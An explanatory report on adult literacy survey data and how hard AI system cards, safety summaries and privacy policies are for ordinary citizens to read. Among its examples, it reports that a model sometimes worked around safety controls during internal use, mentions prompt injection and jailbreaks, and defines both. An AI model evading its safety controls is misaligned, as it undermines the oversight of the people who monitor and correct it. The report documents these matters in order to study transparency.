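# Adult literacy and public oversight of AI: who can read the disclosures, and what works for those who cannot

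## What people are asked to read in order to oversee AI

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the ways people who neither build nor run AI systems can learn about them and influence how others build and use them. Much of it depends on written documents. Developers publish reports on the models they release, companies post privacy policies, public bodies send letters about decisions that software helped to make, and governments put proposed rules to voters. A disclosure is any document in which a developer or user of an AI system tells others about the system, its risks or its decisions. Adult literacy affects public oversight because international tests have found that many adults cannot reliably use long, difficult text.

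In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was a new large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, from the American company Anthropic. A citizen who wanted to know whether it was safe would have consulted Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report whose table of contents runs to page 246. In the two-page summary at the front, Anthropic judges that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations". It also says that the model is somewhat more vulnerable than its predecessor to prompt injection (text planted in, say, a web page, which an AI system mistakes for instructions from its user), but that safeguards close the gap in practice.

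A citizen who read every page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, would still have only part of the company's account of risk. A system card covers one new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment, while a separate Risk Report sets out the overall level of risk from Anthropic's models (p. 13). The thresholds that the tests refer to are in a third document, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. With the information split this way, a casual reader might miss important context. The *System Card* rates the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against human intentions as "low", which might reassure a reader who doesn't know that the previous rating was "very low" and that recent incidents had made the company less certain. The summary mentions the change, but the fuller discussion is in the August Risk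 Report.

Anthropic's shorter pages refer readers to its system cards. The trust and safety section of Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5* has one sentence on testing, a pointer to the system card and two sentences on safeguards against misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also referred readers to the system card for the full safety tests.

### Literacy and its neighbours

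The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests adults aged 16 to 65. *The assessment frameworks for Cycle 2 of PIAAC* defines literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts" for purposes that include taking part in society. The definition therefore covers reading in order to vote or complain.

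The verbs cover more than decoding words. In *What PIAAC Measures*, the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the survey in the United States, defines accessing as getting hold of a relevant text and finding the right passage in it. Evaluating includes judging whether the content and its source are accurate and reliable. Of the test's 80 literacy tasks, 30 are about access, 35 about understanding, and only 15 about evaluation and reflection.

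The OECD notes that many of the test's texts come from real life with little or no editing, and that some are badly organised. The survey is therefore a better guide than a school comprehension exercise to how people cope with an actual privacy policy. But according to NCES, it leaves out tasks with very long or complex sets of documents because testing time is short. That excludes tasks like reading a system card that relies on a risk report and a policy.

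The OECD divides the survey's 500-point scale into proficiency levels. Low literacy means a score at or below Level 1. People at Level 1 can use short, clearly signposted texts, typically a single page of up to a few hundred words. Dense text means long text with unfamiliar vocabulary, scattered information and distracting detail, like the texts in the survey's tasks at Level 3 and above.

Several other things are easy to confuse with literacy, and each calls for a different remedy.

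Numeracy, which the OECD tests separately from literacy, is the ability to find, use and reason about numbers, percentages, tables and charts in everyday settings. Reading AI disclosures takes a lot of it. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A reader has to convert that to fewer than one in 10,000 and recognize that the number of incidents depends on how many outputs were monitored.

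AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems are and do. PIAAC does not test it, and its tasks require no specialist knowledge, so a historian could score near the top without knowing what a prompt injection is. Conversely, a delivery driver who reads with difficulty may know a good deal from daily experience about how an app assigns jobs.

The OECD's survey tests what people can do now, not how much schooling they had. Participants range from people who finished only primary school to people with doctorates, and the OECD avoids formal mathematical notation because most adults left school long ago. A low score doesn't measure intelligence either. Someone who struggles to read a page of print may follow the same argument and judge it shrewdly when another person explains it aloud.

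Command of the national language is harder to separate from reading ability, because people take the test in the language or languages their country has chosen. The OECD notes that in countries with high immigration, a substantial share of people may have limited proficiency in those languages. A nurse who reads novels in Tagalog could get a low score in Norwegian. A good translation would solve most of the nurse's problem but would not help a native Norwegian speaker with low literacy.

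### The documents

The technical disclosures originated among engineers. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the main types. The documents that ordinary people are more likely to see come from elsewhere, mostly consumer protection, administrative law and elections.

- Model cards describe a single trained model: its intended uses, the misuses its makers can foresee, its measured performance and its data. They chiefly address people who might build something with the model, who can use them to pick one model over another. Datasheets do a similar job for the data that developers train models on.
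- System cards, as NTIA describes them, cover a whole AI system, which often consists of several models working together. The leading developers now use the name for the report on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish when they release a model. Researchers, auditors, journalists and regulators can use one to check a developer's conclusions against its evidence.
- Safety frameworks are developers' published accounts of how they identify and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one. They address governments, investors and critics, who can compare what a company promised with what it did.
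- Privacy policies address every user of a service. Someone who understood one could refuse consent, change a setting or ask the company to delete data.
- Notices that AI is in use address people at the moment they deal with a system, such as a chatbot or software that sorts job applications. A reader could ask for a human being, or treat the answers with more caution.
- Explanations of individual decisions address one person, for example someone whose loan application a bank has refused. That person could correct a wrong fact or appeal.
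- Ballot and consultation texts address voters and residents, who can vote on a proposal or send in comments before officials settle it.

The documents' names are a poor guide to their contents. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described a product that routed each request to one of several models, while Anthropic's cards centre on a model, its tests and the decision to release it. It adds that none of these documents amounts to a verdict, which is roughly what the citizen asking about safety was hoping for.

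The field also disagrees about who the readers are. NTIA collected comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, wanted such documents to help experts and trained members of the community. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that one type, the AI service card, should suit the "average person". A group of researchers at Berkeley called long model and system cards incredibly important but said they "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". These are opinions from interested parties, and nobody had tested them on readers. But the intended reader matters when judging whether system cards are too hard, since a document for auditors has not failed merely because a lay reader gives up on it. NTIA favoured publishing the same information at several levels of detail.

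### The channels of oversight

Reading is useful for oversight only if the reader can act on it. The most familiar way to act is to vote, either in elections, where AI is one issue among many, or in ballots on a particular measure. Between votes, people can apply public pressure through petitions, protests, campaigns and letters to representatives. Those with a grievance of their own, often about one decision, can complain or appeal. Consumers can leave a product they distrust, but they can't switch to another provider for a government service such as tax collection. People can also respond to consultations, in which a public body asks for views before it decides.

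The remaining channel is delegation, in which citizens leave most of the reading of disclosures to intermediaries such as regulators, auditors, journalists and campaign groups. Some of the material is open only to intermediaries. NTIA gives the example of information about large training runs, which developers may give to the government in confidence, so even citizens who read very well have to rely on officials.

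These channels differ in who has to read what. An appeal can fail because one person misunderstood a letter, while a campaign against a company may need only one reporter to read the whole system card.

### From publication to action

A document can contribute to oversight only if someone writes it and people then find it, read it, understand it, believe it (or have good reason not to) and act on it.

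Model cards often omit safety information, and better reading skills among the public cannot make up for that. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and often not much.

Finding the information is the next difficulty. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their material, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Someone who has learned where to look in one card must search again in the next. The team did not watch anyone search, however, so how much time readers lose to the inconsistent names is unknown.

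Whether people read the document depends on their time and motivation as well as their reading skill. A lawyer who could understand all 246 pages of the Opus 4.8 card may well decide not to spend a weekend on it.

Literacy, numeracy and AI literacy matter most directly for understanding a disclosure. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 4.8 itself, with some outside testers, so a careful reader may understand the results completely and still want independent confirmation before believing them. Better reading could reasonably make people trust a disclosure less. A person who has read, understood and believed the Opus 4.8 card can stop using the product or write to a legislator, but has no right to appeal the model's release.

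So literacy bears mainly on two links, reading and understanding, with a weaker influence on finding the right passage and judging the source. How much it matters in total depends on the other links, because the losses multiply. Once a document exists, the share of people who end up acting on it is

found × read × understood × believed × acted on,

where each factor counts only those who got past the one before. Take some invented figures. Of 1,000 people who would like to know whether a model is safe, 100 find the system card, 20 of them read it and 8 of those understand it. A rewrite that doubled the rate of understanding would add 8 people. Now take 1,000 people who receive a letter stopping a benefit. All of them have the letter, 800 read it and 320 understand it, and the same doubling adds 320. If real figures look anything like this, low literacy does its greatest direct damage where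 people already have the document in hand and a strong reason to read it. The multiplication is tidier than life, though. People who have struggled with official letters before may leave the next one unopened, in which case low literacy has cut the share who read as well as the share who understand.

One person can read a disclosure on behalf of thousands. Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November 2026 and announced them in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Within two days the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a long commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It concentrates on what is new, accepts the company's judgement on biological weapons, and rejects its judgement that the model had not reached the threshold for risks from automated research. This gives citizens a second opinion, which a developer's own card cannot supply. But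 the commentary has 37 headings in its table of contents and assumes readers know much of the vocabulary, so most people would need someone to read it for them too.

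## Estimating how many adults can read a given text

Estimating how many people can understand a disclosure requires knowing how well its readers read and how hard its content is, preferably on the same scale. The OECD designed the Survey of Adult Skills to place people and reading tasks on one scale. For the 2023 edition, interviewers tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, including England and the Flemish Region of Belgium, which took part without the rest of their countries.

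### How the survey works

Each session begins with an interview about the person's age, education, work and background. The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* explains that the person then works alone on a tablet while the interviewer stays nearby. The person first answers eight literacy and eight numeracy questions, which sort people by ability. Those who fail these questions get only component tasks, which are short exercises in the basic skills that reading and arithmetic depend on. People who pass with a low score do the component tasks and then the main test. Most of those who pass with a high score go straight to the main test, where software usually picks harder or easier questions based on their earlier answers. Each person on the main test takes two of its three subjects (literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving), so the results describe populations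 much better than individuals.

In the literacy components, people decide whether a sentence makes sense, or read a short passage and pick the word that fits. Without these exercises, researchers would learn little from the survey about someone who fails nearly every question on the main test. The 2023 edition was the first to count them towards the main literacy score.

Some people cannot take the interview because they don't speak the language. For them the OECD introduced the doorstep interview, a short questionnaire on a tablet in 43 languages. It includes no test, so the OECD estimates their scores from facts such as age and schooling, using the people who did only the component tasks as a guide. These estimates place nearly all doorstep respondents at the bottom of the scale. Yet 31% of these respondents have a qualification beyond secondary school, according to the OECD's *How many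 adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, published in 2026. They made up only 1.7% of respondents across the survey, but about a quarter of the adults with low skills in Denmark.

### What adults at each level can do

A person's score is the difficulty at which they get tasks right 67% of the time. In an example from the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, someone who scores 300 points in literacy has a 67% chance of getting a task of difficulty 300 right, a 95% chance at difficulty 250 and a 28% chance at difficulty 350.

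The table summarizes the description of each literacy level and gives the average share of adults at that level across the participating OECD countries and economies. Both come from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

| Level | Score | Literacy | Numeracy | What readers at this level can usually do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | Tell whether a sentence makes sense; find a word or number in a very short text |
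| Level 1 | 176–225 | 17.1% | 16.3% | Find clearly signposted information on a single page of up to a few hundred words |
| Level 2 | 226–275 | 31.4% | 30.6% | Find and paraphrase information in longer texts and simple websites, with some distracting detail |
| Level 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | 30.6% | Piece together meaning from dense or lengthy texts, and compare sources that disagree |
| Level 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | 12.2% | Work through long, dense, multi-page texts on unfamiliar or abstract subjects |
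| Level 5 | 376 and over | 1.1% | 1.7% | Probably combine several dense texts and weigh their arguments; the survey has no literacy tasks this hard |

The sample tasks are less demanding than some of these descriptions suggest. Below Level 1 (difficulty 161), people read a text message from a bank to find how long a code is valid. Near the top of Level 1 (215), they search a brochure for the number of docking points in a city's bicycle scheme, among several other numbers that could mislead them. In one of the hardest Level 2 tasks (270), they have to work out that a six-page recycling website gives the instructions for ordering a cart under "Frequently Asked Questions". At the top of Level 3 (325), they read an employee's account of an online course and decide which of the advertised benefits it supports. A Level 4 task (362) asks for a statement that both a blogger and the director of a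 study would accept.

Most adults with low literacy can read. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* found that adults with low skills got most of the sentence exercises right, but read slowly and unreliably. Those at Level 1 took about 6 seconds a sentence, compared with about 4 at the highest levels. Someone who has to work at each sentence has less attention left for what the paragraph means, so a page of short, plain sentences may suit this reader when a page of qualifications does not.

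Numeracy has a similar spread, with 24.9% of adults at Level 1 or below and 44.5% at Level 3 or above. Adults at Level 2 can evaluate simple claims involving numbers, but the OECD mentions judging whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim only at Level 5, which 1.7% of adults reach. Checking whether a developer's test results justify its conclusions about safety is much the same task.

In 2026 the OECD reported that 31% of adults were at or below Level 1 in literacy, numeracy or both. Of these, 64% were weak in both, 20% only in literacy and 16% only in numeracy. So about one adult in 20 reads at Level 2 or better but has low numeracy, and could understand a disclosure's sentences but misread its percentages.

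### From levels to a share of readers

Dense text begins at Level 3. On average, 42.6% of adults score at that level or higher, so as a first estimate, a little over two in five can reliably use dense text. The Level 4 description also includes abstract subjects and texts several pages long, and only 11.7% of adults score at that level or higher. For a long policy document, one in nine adults may be a better first estimate.

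Which figure applies depends on what the reader needs from the document. The OECD rates the difficulty of tasks rather than texts, and one text can support both easy and hard tasks. A Level 1 reader may well find the contact address in a privacy policy, while a Level 3 reader might be unable to work out from the same policy which companies receive her data.

The levels are also not a wall with readers on one side and non-readers on the other. Someone at the very bottom of Level 3 should succeed on about half of the tasks at that level, and someone in the middle on about two thirds. To estimate how many people would succeed on a particular task, one therefore has to add up the chances across the whole population:

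share who succeed = sum over all levels of (share of adults at the level × their chance of success).

Roughly 41 out of 100 adults would succeed at a task of difficulty 300, in the middle of Level 3, not counting the few successes at Level 1 or below. This estimate assumes that everyone in a level scores near its midpoint, and that the chances of success in the OECD's example depend only on the gap between person and task. About 31 of the 100 adults are at Level 3, and 21 of them would succeed. About 31 more are at Level 2, and 9 of those would succeed, as would 11 of the 12 at Levels 4 and 5. The total is close to the 43 people who score at Level 3 or higher, but it includes 9 from Level 2 and leaves out 10 from Level 3.

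For a task of difficulty 350, in the middle of Level 4, the same arithmetic gives about 17 adults in 100 who would succeed, even without counting anyone at Level 2 or below. Only 12 in 100 score at Level 4 or above. About half of the successes come from Level 3 readers, who each have a modest chance but far outnumber those at Level 4 or above. For a single hard question, the share of adults who score at or above its level can therefore underestimate how many would answer it correctly.

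This estimate can be too optimistic for a whole document. A person appealing against a decision may need to understand the reason for it, the deadline and what evidence to send. If they had a 67% chance of understanding each one, and the chances were independent, they would get all three right 30% of the time. But someone who understands the reason will probably also find the deadline, so the chances are not independent and the true figure would be between 30% and 67%.

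The national average may also be a poor guide to the readers of a particular text. People who receive a letter about a benefit, for example, are more likely than others to be out of work. The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* gives the employment status of weak and stronger readers, from which one can calculate that in 2023 about 42% of Americans outside the labour force had low literacy, against about 22% of those in work. The first group includes students, carers and early retirees as well as people on benefits, so 42% is only a rough guide to the readers of such a letter, though probably a better one than the national figure.

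### Differences between countries

The share of adults with low literacy ranges from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. Finland has the largest share of strong readers, with 35% at Level 4 or 5, compared with 2% in Chile and Lithuania. A text that requires Level 4 reading skills would therefore exclude about two-thirds of adults in Finland and nearly all adults in Chile and Lithuania.

| Country or economy | Average literacy score | Average numeracy score | Low in literacy or numeracy |
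|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 289 | 291 | 13% |
| Finland | 296 | 294 | 15% |
| England | 272 | 268 | 24% |
| Germany | 266 | 273 | 26% |
| OECD average | 260 | 263 | 31% |
| France | 255 | 257 | 33% |
| United States | 258 | 249 | 37% |
| Italy | 245 | 244 | 42% |
| Chile | 218 | 214 | 61% |

A country's average literacy score does not show how widely its readers vary. The American average is about the same as the OECD average, but the gap between the top and bottom tenths of American readers is over 160 points, compared with an OECD average of 140. Lithuania has a much lower average score and a gap of under 115 points. One version of a notice might suit most Lithuanians, but an American agency's readers range from very weak to very strong.

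Countries also differ in how far their weakest readers are from Level 2. Among Irish adults with low literacy or numeracy, the median literacy score is 212, just 14 points below that level. In Finland that group is about half the size, but its median is 189. Moderate editing could plausibly bring a document within reach of many of the Irish readers. It would help fewer of the Finnish readers, who may need something other than written text.

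Poland's results call for caution, because a high share of the people tested there gave unusual patterns of answers.

### Whether literacy is falling

Between 2017 and 2023, the share of American adults with low literacy rose from 19% to 28%, according to NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024). The share at Level 3 or above in literacy fell from 48% to 44%, and the share with low numeracy rose from 29% to 34%. NCES head Peggy Carr spoke of a "dwindling middle".

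Older U.S. figures can confuse the comparison. NCES once estimated that 21% of U.S. adults, or 43.0 million, had low English literacy. That total included 8.2 million people whom interviewers could not question or test because of a language barrier or a disability. Without them, the share falls to about 18%.

A country's reading scores can fall without anyone's reading getting worse if the population ages or more people arrive who are still learning the language. The OECD adjusted for these changes in the 27 countries with results from both rounds of the survey, about a decade apart. It reweighted the new results to match the earlier population by age, gender and migration background, and left out the doorstep interviews, which the first round did not have. Before reweighting, the share of adults with low literacy or numeracy had risen significantly in 11 countries and fallen in two, Denmark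 and Finland. After reweighting, it had fallen in seven: Canada, Chile, Denmark, England, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

The size of the correction varies by country. In Austria the rise shrinks from about ten percentage points to about six. Norway and Sweden go from no significant change to a fall of around five points. In Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic the correction makes little difference, and the OECD concludes that skills there have weakened. A country planning its public notices has to write for the people who live there now, so the uncorrected share is the relevant one. The corrected trend helps to explain that share.

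Changes in the makeup of the population explain little of the rise in low literacy among American adults. According to the University of Hamburg, the rate rose about nine percentage points, from 17.6% in 2012 to 27.0% in 2023. Based on its table, the rate rose from about 14% to 22% among people born in the United States and from about 41% to 50% among those born abroad. If both rates had stayed at their 2012 levels, growth in the foreign-born population would have raised the overall rate by about one percentage point. The same calculation for changes in age shows no rise. US-born adults account for about two thirds of the actual increase.

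Worse reading may not explain the whole rise in low literacy. In the Hamburg figures, the rate among Americans with a qualification beyond secondary school roughly tripled in eleven years, from about 4.5% to 13%. It seems unlikely that so many educated people lost the ability to use a page of text in that time. Newer qualifications may certify less than older ones did. The test also changed, and people may have tried less hard on it.

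The OECD kept many of the old questions so that it could link the two rounds statistically, and it allows for error in the link. But it updated the definitions of literacy and numeracy to cover more digital reading, moved the whole test to tablets and included the component tasks in the main scores. It advises readers to rely on broad patterns rather than small differences. A nine-point rise is more than a small difference, but it is unclear how much of it came from the changes to the test. The doorstep interviews can't have added much in the United States, where 0.9% of respondents were interviewed that way.

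### The claim that most Americans read below a sixth-grade level

Many Americans know the survey for a different statistic, that 54% of adults read below a sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12). There is a respectable source for the percentage but not for the grade level.

NCES set out to estimate literacy in every American county. Its survey had tested 12,330 people in 185 counties between 2012 and 2017, but most counties had no participants. So NCES's contractors built a statistical model that predicted literacy from local facts such as education, poverty and health insurance. NCES describes the results as predictions of how adults in each place would have done if they had taken the test.

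*Assessing the Economic Gains of Eradicating Illiteracy* (Rothwell, 2020) used these estimates to study how much richer the country would be if everyone read well. Jonathan Rothwell, an economist at the polling company Gallup, wrote it for the Barbara Bush Foundation, a literacy charity. He counted everyone below Level 3 as lacking proficiency, which gave 54% of adults aged 16 to 74, or 130 million people. He describes the levels without using school grades and notes that people at Level 2 can read well enough to evaluate product reviews.

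The grades appeared in the charity's announcement the next day. The Barbara Bush Foundation's *New Study Finds the U.S. Could Be Losing $2.2 Trillion Annually* (2020) described the 54% as reading "below the equivalent of a sixth grade level" and credited the figure to the Department of Education. It matched the survey's levels to grades throughout but gave no study or method for the conversion. Rothwell had found average incomes of nearly $63,000 at Level 3 and almost $48,000 at Level 2, which the announcement reported as the incomes of adults who read at a sixth-grade level and at "a third to fifth grade level".

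Schmidt (2022) repeated the claim in *Reading the numbers*, an article for the American research group APM Research Lab, and that August Snopes' *Do More Than Half of Americans Read Below 6th-Grade Level?* (2022) rated it true. In November 2024 APM Research Lab deleted the sentence, explaining that the survey's organisers had discouraged such comparisons. The following month a fact check by the American television station KSDK, *Recent claims about American literacy statistics are misleading*, traced the 54% to APM's article, though the foundation's announcement is a year and a half older. The claim was still in use in 2026. Haspel and Greco (2026) rebutted it in *Are most Americans illiterate?* after the commentator Matthew Yglesias used it to argue that the typical American would struggle to understand journalism. The Barbara Bush Foundation has since added that 28% of adults read below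 a third-grade level.

The 54% figure is about right as the share of people below Level 3. In the survey itself, 52% of Americans aged 16 to 65 scored below that level in 2017 and 56% did in 2023. But the OECD average is 57.4%, so if the conversion to grade levels were sound, most adults in OECD countries would read below a sixth-grade level.

The conversion fails because nothing connects the two scales. The survey gave its tasks to adults. To find which scores correspond to sixth grade, someone would have to give the same tasks to schoolchildren and see how each grade scored. Even then, the result might mean little. NCES's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that NCES declined to set grade equivalents for an earlier adult survey because adults often have uneven skills, which makes grades unsuitable for describing them. A warehouse supervisor may read safety notices and shift tables faster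 than any child and still struggle with a school comprehension passage about a poem.

The estimate also depends on which level counts as proficient. Rothwell put the threshold at Level 3. The OECD's 2026 study treats Levels 2 and 3 together as enough for adults to function independently in work and daily life. By that standard, 28% of American adults had inadequate literacy in 2023, half the share under Rothwell's threshold. NCES adds that the survey's designers did not set out to find a minimum level that everyone needs.

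An agency that believes this mistaken claim may write its notices to a sixth-grade score on a readability formula and assume that nearly half of adults can then follow them. The survey does not support that assumption. It would be safer to compare what a notice requires of readers with what people at Levels 1 and 2 can do.

### What the survey misses

People aged 55 to 65 score lower than younger adults in every subject, so including those over 65 would probably raise the share with low literacy. The United States also tests people aged 66 to 74. The survey excludes people in prisons, hospitals, nursing homes and military barracks, and many countries' samples miss undocumented immigrants. Some of these people have a particular interest in how officials use software to make decisions about them.

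Others declined to take part. The American response rate was 28%, and rates elsewhere ranged from 27% to 73%, according to NCES's *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes*. Statisticians adjust the results so that the sample matches the population in age, education, birthplace and other respects. If weak readers turn interviewers away more often than stronger readers of the same age and schooling, these adjustments can't fully correct for it.

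The 2023 results also represent only about 673 million adults, under a tenth of the world's population. No African country took part, nor did China or India, and Chile was the only participant from Latin America. An AI company with users on every continent therefore cannot take the OECD's 26% as the share of its users with low literacy.

The survey also doesn't measure how well people read in other languages. Singapore tested people in English, though 54% of adults there said another language was their first. The average score was 255 in literacy and 274 in numeracy, a gap that looks more like unfamiliarity with English than a general lack of skill. The American test was also in English only. By Rothwell's figures, 84% of people in the area around McAllen, Texas, are below Level 3, and he notes the area's large Latin American immigrant population. It is unknown how many of them could read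 a dense text in Spanish. A city planning a consultation there would need to find out before choosing between translation and simpler wording.

Finally, the test encouraged people to keep reading in ways that most documents do not. It had no time limit, the interviewer urged people to persist, and Americans who finished it received $100. Someone who meets a privacy policy while installing an app has no such encouragement and wants to start using the app, so the survey's shares probably overestimate how many users will understand the policy. The shares could be too low for a letter that threatens a person's income, because that reader has more at stake than anyone taking the test did and can ask a relative or neighbour to help them read it.

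## Measuring how hard an AI disclosure is to read

The Survey of Adult Skills rates the difficulty of reading tasks, but nobody appears to have placed a system card or an AI company's privacy policy on its scale, so their difficulty has to be measured another way. The simplest measure is length, which shows how much time the document takes to read. A readability formula estimates difficulty from features such as sentence length and word length. A comprehension test takes more work because it needs real readers, but it is the only one of the three that shows whether people understood the document.

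### Length

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is about 438,000 characters long, including spaces. Words in the executive summary's paragraph on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) average 6.2 characters, including the space after each word. If the rest of the card is similar, it has roughly 70,000 words.

*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the card takes 294 minutes to read, or just under five hours. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so they would need about four to seven hours.

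The real reading time is probably longer. The calculation assumes that people read every word at a steady pace and spend no time on the charts. The card's words also seem longer than usual, averaging about 5.1 letters or digits in the alignment paragraph, compared with 4.6 letters in ordinary non-fiction. Brysbaert's correction for word length would lower the pace to about 215 words a minute and raise the time to nearly five and a half hours. People also take longer when nobody is watching. In an experiment Brysbaert describes, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory, while others took 69 minutes at home and understood it no better.

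The cards have grown quickly. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Opus 4.8 card is about twice as long as the Claude 4 card.

Extra length can help oversight. Mamirov and colleagues graded how fully model cards covered each subject and found that over 80% of the cards had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Filling such gaps would make the cards more useful to auditors, though other readers would have more text to get through.

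Few people need to read a whole card. Someone who wants to know how well Opus 4.8 resists prompt injection can turn to that section, which is about nine pages long, or 11 minutes of reading at the average pace. But the contents list won't help a reader who wonders whether a stranger could trick the model into forwarding her emails unless she knows that engineers call this prompt injection.

Anthropic also publishes much shorter texts. The executive summary of the Opus 4.8 card has a little over 500 words and takes about two minutes to read. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a website that summarizes its models, has an entry of about 1,500 words on Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, which takes about six minutes. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a proposal for a short document on the risks and benefits of an AI system, mentions research that links a document's length to how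 well people understand it and how much they trust the AI. For texts this short, though, the wording is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the reading time.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

A computer can apply a readability formula to any document in seconds. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which researchers often use on privacy policies, expresses difficulty as an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

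Grade 12 is the last year of high school, and a four-year university degree ends at grade 16.

The alignment paragraph in the Opus 4.8 summary has 123 words in 4 sentences (30.75 words per sentence) and 222 syllables (1.80 per word). The formula gives 0.39 × 30.75 + 11.8 × 1.80 − 15.59, which comes to 17.7 (without rounding the syllable figure), well into postgraduate study. The table compares this paragraph with another from the same summary and two from the Hub's entry on Sonnet 5.5. These hand counts leave out paragraph labels and treat numbers as if read aloud, so "4.8" has three syllables.

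| Passage | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 card, alignment | 123 | 4 | 222 | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.8 card, cybersecurity | 59 | 3 | 108 | 13.7 |
| Hub, alignment risk | 143 | 6 | 237 | 13.3 |
| Hub, making up facts | 90 | 5 | 136 | 9.3 |

The Hub's paragraph on making up facts scores more than eight grades below the card's paragraph on alignment. Shorter sentences account for about five of those grades and shorter words for the rest. But it is easier to write plainly about wrong answers than about a model's hidden intentions. When both texts deal with alignment, the gap narrows to about four grades, which is still sizeable. The Hub's version also explains some terms that the card's summary leaves undefined.

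Scores also vary a good deal within each document. The card's paragraph on cybersecurity scores about the same as the Hub's on alignment risk. In passages this short, one long sentence can change the score by a grade or more, so a fair comparison would need many passages from each document, matched by subject. The score also depends on the counting rules. Software that treated every number as one syllable would score the card's alignment paragraph at 16.8.

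### What the formula leaves out

The sentence "The red team found a jailbreak" has six words and seven syllables, so the formula puts it at grade 0.5, between kindergarten and first grade. To understand it, a reader has to know that a red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and that a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to break its rules. AI researchers have built much of their jargon from short, familiar words, so the formula often fails to register it as difficult.

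The score also does not depend on whether the writer has supplied the background a reader needs. The Hub's paragraph on making up facts opens with a sentence explaining what it means for an AI model to "hallucinate". Without that sentence, the paragraph has 78 words, 4 sentences and 114 syllables, and the grade is still 9.3.

The formula also ignores structure. Shuffling the sentences of a system card, or moving the most important warning from the first page to the last, would not change the grade. Neither would useless headings, although readers of a 246-page document rely on headings to find information.

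Writers who know that someone will judge them by the formula can lower their score without helping readers. The card's alignment paragraph contains two dashes, each followed by words that could stand as a sentence. Replacing both with full stops lowers the grade from 17.7 to 13.7 without changing a word. The shorter sentences might be slightly easier to read, but they are unlikely to require four fewer years of schooling. Cutting connecting words such as "because" can also lower the score, but may leave readers to work out how the sentences relate.

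In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared formulas and other measures with human judgements in five collections of English texts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the texts in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The Flesch grade had a correlation of 0.58 on one set of explanations written by people, but only 0.15 on summaries of scientific papers, the material most like a system card. The lower figure was not statistically significant by the team's standard. On average, counting the difficult words correlated better with human judgements than the formulas did.

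The team also looked at why people had judged 90 explanations to be at elementary, high school or graduate level. Vocabulary was a reason for 72 of the explanations, and sentence structure for 34. People also mentioned the amount of detail and whether schools teach the subject at a certain age. The formula includes none of these factors except vocabulary, which it captures only roughly because hard words tend to be long.

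The measures that came closest to human judgement used a language model, Llama 3.3, to rate each text. Their correlations reached 0.73, and a newer model might do better. But Belem and colleagues compared all of these measures with people's opinions of a text's difficulty, or with the level its writers had aimed at, and did not test whether anyone had understood it. An AI rating may be better than a formula for finding passages that need rewriting, but it only predicts how difficult they are.

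A high grade on a readability formula is a good reason to review a passage, but a low grade is much weaker evidence that the passage is easy. A company that met a target of grade 8, for example, would not have shown that people can use its document.

### Privacy policies for language models

In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to documents that AI companies write for every user. They used an internet archive to collect 74 versions of the privacy policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, up to August 2025. For Google and Meta, whose main policies cover much besides AI, they collected only supplementary documents. They also compared successive versions and sorted 3,463 edits by subject.

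The AI companies' policies average 3,346 words, or about 14 minutes' reading. xAI's are the longest, averaging 5,646 words across nine versions, more than twice as long as Mistral's. Tao and colleagues report that the policies are 53.6% longer than those of ordinary websites and apps in 2019. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because other companies' policies may also have grown since then. Popular services also had longer policies to begin with, averaging about 3,200 words in 2018. The AI companies' policies are only about 5% longer than that.

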